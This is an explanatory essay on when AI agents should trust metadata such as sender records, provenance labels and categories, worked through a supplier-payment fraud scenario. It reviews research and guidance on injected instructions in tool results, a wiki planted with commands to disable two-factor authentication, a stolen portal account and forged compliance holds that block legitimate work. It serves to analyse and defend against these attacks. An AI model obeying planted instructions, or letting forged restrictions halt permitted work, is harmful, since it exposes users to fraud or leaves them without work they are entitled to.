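The high figures for the altered record reflect correct behavior by the models. Xiao had changed the document's approval to "revoked" and its status to "withdrawn", and had made matching changes in the register of reports. The models were instructed to treat official records as authoritative and had no independent evidence of tampering, so they were right to stop. Preventing this attack requires controls on who can edit the register, since a model that ignored such an entry would also ignore genuine withdrawals.

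## Should an agent ever treat metadata as authoritative?

An agent treats a metadata field as authoritative when it acts on the field without checking it further. Whether it should do so depends on what question it is using the field to answer, who supplied the field, and how much harm a mistake would do. People who disagree about whether to trust metadata often have different questions in mind.

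### Authoritative for what

Suppose the roofing supplier emails a new account number, and the firm's mail server records that the message came from the supplier's domain. The purchasing agent could check four things about the email, and the server's record is relevant to each in a different way.

| Question | Who could settle it | What the domain record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: did the supplier's mail system send this? | The receiving mail server | The answer |
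| Permission: may an email change the supplier's payment record? | The firm's managers | Only the identity of whoever is asking |
| Relevance: does this email concern the invoice now due? | Anyone who reads both | Very little |
| Truth: does account 4471 belong to the supplier? | The supplier's bank | Some evidence |

A label can settle a question of permission, though not a question of fact, because a record can create permission. When the finance director enters an approval in the payments register, that entry is the approval, and the agent only needs to check whether the director really made it. But an entry listing account 4471 as the roofing supplier's does not make the account belong to the supplier.

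### On whose word, and at what stakes

Identical metadata values can deserve different amounts of trust if they were obtained in different ways. *From OA colors to observable access states* (2026), a commentary on the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, gives the example of a research article's licence. The catalogue might have read it from machine-readable metadata, inferred it from the publisher's text or harvested it from a repository, and these are not equally good evidence. The commentary also recommends that "unknown license" distinguish a page that states no licence from a licence that the software failed to read. An agent's "unverified" label needs a similar distinction, because a failed check is a much stronger reason for distrust than the absence of a check.

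If an agent fills in the "source" field of its notes by asking a language model where its answer came from, the agent should not later treat that field as settled. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model a question, its answer and the numbered sentences of the source text, then asked which sentences the answer came from. Roughly half of what the model supplied was not verifiable.

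The stakes determine how reliable a field has to be. Let *p* be the chance that the field is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. Skipping the check makes sense when

(1 − *p*) *L* < *c*.

If a phone call that costs $20 of somebody's time could verify a $40,000 invoice, an agent should skip the call only when the probability *p* that the metadata is correct exceeds 99.95%. A field that is right 60% of the time would be enough for deciding which of two newsletters to summarise.

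Shi and colleagues propose a related rule for an agent's actions. They multiply trust in the agent's beliefs, *T*(belief), by trust in its plan, *T*(plan), and divide by the riskiness of the action, *R*:

*T*(belief) × *T*(plan) / *R*.

The agent acts alone if the ratio of trust to risk is above an upper threshold and asks the user if it is between the two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the software blocks the action. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2 and both trust values are 0.9. At a risk of 0.3, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 2.7, so the agent could act alone. At a risk of 0.9, the ratio is 0.9, so the software would block the action. The rule rightly demands more trust for riskier actions, but a single value for trust in the agent's beliefs does not show which of the four questions somebody has answered. An email from a supplier's stolen account could score very well on origin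 and still contain a false account number.

### The case against

The argument that no metadata should ever be authoritative has three premises:

1. If an item's author can write its label, the label is no evidence of where the item came from.
2. An authenticated label shows where an item came from, but not whether it is true.
3. Agents act on what they take to be true.

It would follow that no label is ever enough for an agent to act on.

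An agent generally should not treat a label as authoritative if the content's author can write it. The exceptions are labels that work against the author's interests. For example, an email that its sender labels as an advertisement probably is one.

The SolarWinds updates showed that content from a genuine source can be unsound, and a claim from a weak source can still be true. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents use provenance, describes an agent reporting that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204. Every page the agent found gives that date, but all of them depend on a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. The agent is wrong to call the date well documented, though the date may be correct. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly argues that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does or whether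 it does what the person it works for intends.

Still, origin is evidence about truth. If a message certainly comes from a supplier who is right 95% of the time, it is reliable enough for rescheduling a delivery, but not for the $40,000 invoice, which requires 99.95%. The argument works only if agents must establish a claim beyond doubt before acting on it, and no purchasing department could operate under that rule.

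Agents act on commands as well as facts. When a user tells an agent to cancel an order, the agent has to know that the user sent the message and has the right to cancel. It doesn't have to check whether the instruction is true, because commands are neither true nor false. The case against treating metadata as authoritative therefore holds for factual claims when a mistake would be serious, but is much weaker for commands.

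### The case for

The main argument for treating some metadata as authoritative is that checking has to stop somewhere. Suppose the purchasing agent receives the new account number and has an employee phone the supplier. The phone number comes from a supplier record, which a clerk typed in from a contract, which arrived by post. Someone could question each of these in turn, but a firm that required every source to be checked against another could never finish checking and make the payment.

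Automated checks also ultimately rely on a record that the software doesn't verify. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores agents on whether they preserve provenance as they pass a claim along a chain. An output passes if it meets five conditions, which include reporting the same source, evidence and support status as the metadata the agent received. An agent that copies a false source from that metadata would therefore pass.

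*Kairos* (2026) describes a more secure arrangement with the same foundation. A monitor outside the agent keeps a set *T* of values that the agent could have obtained legitimately. When content *v* arrives from a trusted source, the monitor updates the set:

*T*(new) = *T*(old) ∪ {*v*}.

The agent cannot add anything to *T* by writing, so repeating an account number in a note does not make it trusted. But the monitor uses the source's label to decide what enters *T*, and it has to accept that label.

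An agent needs to treat some metadata as authoritative, because otherwise it could not tell its user from a stranger and would have to obey both or neither. The words "pay account 4471" look the same in the user's message and in a thief's email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every message a role, such as developer, user or tool. The application, not the model, sets the role, which determines how much authority the message's instructions have.

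This argument is sound, but it shows only that an agent must take some record as given, not which one. A designer can choose a few records that outsiders cannot write. For remembered payment details, Louck's design depends on only three: the recorded origin, the confirmations of independent trusted parties and the user's approval.

### Three positions

#### Check everything

The strictest position is that an agent should never treat a metadata field as authoritative and should always check it against something else. The strongest objection is that no agent can follow this rule, because the result of each check reaches the agent as another field. If a bank confirms an account number, for example, the agent still has to accept that the reply came from the bank. Making an exception for that reply means accepting that some authenticated fields can be authoritative for some questions.

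#### Match the field to the question

A more moderate position allows an agent to rely on a metadata field only if the field is authenticated, and only for the fact it records. The agent could then use the mail server's record to establish which domain sent the message, but nothing else.

The most serious objection is that authentication fails without any visible sign. An intruder who logs in to a genuine account produces genuine fields. Those fields still correctly identify the account, which is all they were meant to do, but a firm also needs to know who was using the account, and the fields don't show that.

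It can also be hard to tell what a field represents. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an argument called "query", which is search text in one tool but a command that changes a database in another. The paper therefore recommends separate rules for each tool. Its software traces a value back to the user's input or a particular tool output when possible. If it cannot trace a value that carries authority, such as the recipient of a payment, it assigns that value low trust.

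#### Restrict only

On the third position, an agent may use a metadata field to stop an action or lower an item's standing, but never to permit anything. This is attractive because attackers mostly forge labels that make their items look better, and a false "verified" note would gain them nothing.

The strongest objection is that an attacker can also use restrictions to suppress true information. In the trust-weighting experiments, a heavy penalty on untrusted items hid all the evidence the agent needed, and false compliance warnings stopped other agents from finishing legitimate work. Refusing to act can also cause harm, for example when an agent fails to pay a supplier or pass on a fraud warning.

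Items with no restrictive label also pose a logical problem. If the agent acts on them, removing a label amounts to granting permission, and if it refuses by default, whatever lifts the refusal is a permission. The position therefore needs a separate rule about who can authorise an action, and that rule will depend on a field such as the user's role.

A restrictive label that only the model sees may also work better on some claims than on others. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested how four models' scores for possible actions changed when a claim's provenance went from trusted and current to untrusted and stale. In every model, the change had a larger effect when the claim competed with an action than when it supported one. Trust and age changed together, so the result does not show which was responsible. An "untrusted" label may therefore be least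 effective against a false invoice for a payment that the agent already expects to make.

### Four cases

Four cases from the purchasing agent's work separate the positions:

- **A signed falsehood.** A clerk at the roofing supplier mistypes the new account number, and the supplier's software signs the notice.
- **An unsigned truth.** A roofer on site emails that the tiles the firm is about to reorder crack in frost. Nobody else has reported it.
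- **A stolen account.** A thief logs in to the firm's supplier portal as the roofing supplier and enters new bank details.
- **A wrong category.** Somebody has filed the contract with the correct account number under "building maintenance".

The table assumes that an agent following the restrict-only position acts unless a label forbids it.

| Case | Check everything | Match the field to the question | Restrict only |
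|---|---|---|---|
| Signed falsehood | Confirms the number before paying | Accepts that the supplier sent the notice, then confirms the number | Pays the wrong account |
| Unsigned truth | Has someone inspect a tile | Treats the email as a lead and has someone inspect a tile | Ignores the email and reorders |
| Stolen account | Confirms the number before paying | Confirms the number, unless the firm treats the portal as the authority on bank details | Pays the thief |
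| Wrong category | Searches the whole store | Searches the category first, then the whole store | Misses the contract |

If the restrict-only agent refused by default, it would avoid both bad payments but also block every legitimate change of bank details.

The first two columns mostly agree because mistakes in these cases are serious, but they differ in routine work. When an authenticated email from the supplier moves a delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday, an agent that matches metadata fields to questions can update the diary, while an agent that checks everything has to phone first to confirm. With hundreds of such emails a week, employees would probably start approving the changes without checking them.

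#### The signed falsehood and the stolen account

A signed statement can still be false, so it has to be confirmed by a source independent of the original error. For example, an employee checking a supplier's account number should ask the supplier's bank rather than the clerk who mistyped it.

The stolen account is the harder case for systems that rely on authenticated origin. Louck's requirement of two independent parties is meant to limit the damage, but under the published rule for payments, the software first checks whether the account number came from any untrusted item in memory. If it did not, the software allows the payment without looking for a second party. A firm that lists its supplier portal as a trusted tool would therefore pay the thief based on the portal's data alone. Louck does name a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

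One remedy is to require confirmation for any change to bank details, regardless of how the change is labeled. The agent could still use the portal for delivery dates and invoice totals without confirmation.

#### The unsigned truth and the wrong category

The roofer's email shows why the scope of a restriction matters. If a low trust label keeps the email out of the search results, the agent orders the cracked tiles. If the label only stops the agent from placing or cancelling orders based on the email alone, the agent can still read it and ask for an inspection. A rival manufacturer could send the same email about good tiles, but the result would be one unnecessary inspection, not a cancelled order. The agent should therefore check unverified warnings, for the same reason it should check unverified good news.

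The wrong category is awkward for the restrict-only position, which allows metadata to exclude documents but not to establish that the remaining ones are trustworthy. The category filter follows that rule, yet it excludes the contract containing the correct account number, even though nobody attacked the system. The category correctly records where somebody filed the contract, and the mistake is treating that as proof that the contract is irrelevant.

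Matching the metadata field to the question works best in these cases, as long as the agent confirms expensive changes regardless of their label and restrictions don't hide information. The restrict-only position does worse than one might expect, largely because the choice that seems cautious is often wrong.

### What developers' documents say about tool results and quoted text

The 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* comes closest to matching each metadata field to the question it is used to answer. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text "have no authority by default", so the model must treat any instructions in them as information. Developers and users can delegate authority to these sources, sometimes implicitly. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, the assistant should normally follow the project's README file. OpenAI also wants the model to consider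 where an instruction came from, giving more trust to a file of agent instructions in the current project folder than to a stray text file among the downloads, and none to a random web page.

A user can make a source of instructions legitimate without making every instruction in it legitimate. In one example, the user tells the assistant to follow the security updates on a company wiki, but an intruder has added directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant is supposed to point these out and ask the user before doing anything.

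These rules are about commands. An account number on an invoice is not an instruction, so a rule against obeying the invoice does not determine whether the model should trust the number.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec revision of 29 October 2026 adds a section on context. One example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Because the change itself triggers the question, the rule should cover both the signed falsehood and the stolen account. The section also bars the model from letting preferences it has inferred from context override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. That would limit what an attacker could gain by planting a false preference in memory, at least where the user has given a clear instruction.

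Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found that the order of authority has hardly changed. The spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk, but users can now override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously nobody could. The spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

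Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on character and less on rules than OpenAI's *Model Spec* does. Mowshowitz thinks the new *Model Spec* has, if anything, widened this difference. The two companies largely agree on tool results and quoted text. The constitution also tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If another agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved the action.

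Under the constitution, Claude should also scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful. This brings its treatment of unverified text closer to the restrict-only position. Forged permissions become less useful, but a forged compliance hold is a request to be more careful, so it may help an attacker who wants to stop legitimate work.

### What security bodies recommend on provenance

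Security guidance covers how to record and protect provenance more than how far an agent should believe it. In the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications, the security non-profit OWASP advises developers to track where data came from and how it has changed. For retrieval systems, it recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, and tagging material in the knowledge base to control who can reach it. Access tags use a metadata field for a specific kind of decision, in this case permission. The advice on sources is closer to restrict-only, because data must be verified before it enters the knowledge base.

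MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends keeping a history of each dataset's source and modifications, and checking the cryptographic checksums of models and other AI files. These measures address origin and integrity, which is consistent with the matching position. They do not establish what an agent should do with a document that has a complete history but false content.

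In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. They recommend reliable sources, provenance tracking, hashes to detect tampering, and digital signatures on trusted revisions. Here too, the signatures come closest to matching the field to the question, since they show who approved each revision. Choosing reliable sources is sensible for a training set, where a developer can usually do without any one document, but a purchasing agent that admitted only verified sources would never have seen the roofer's email about the tiles.
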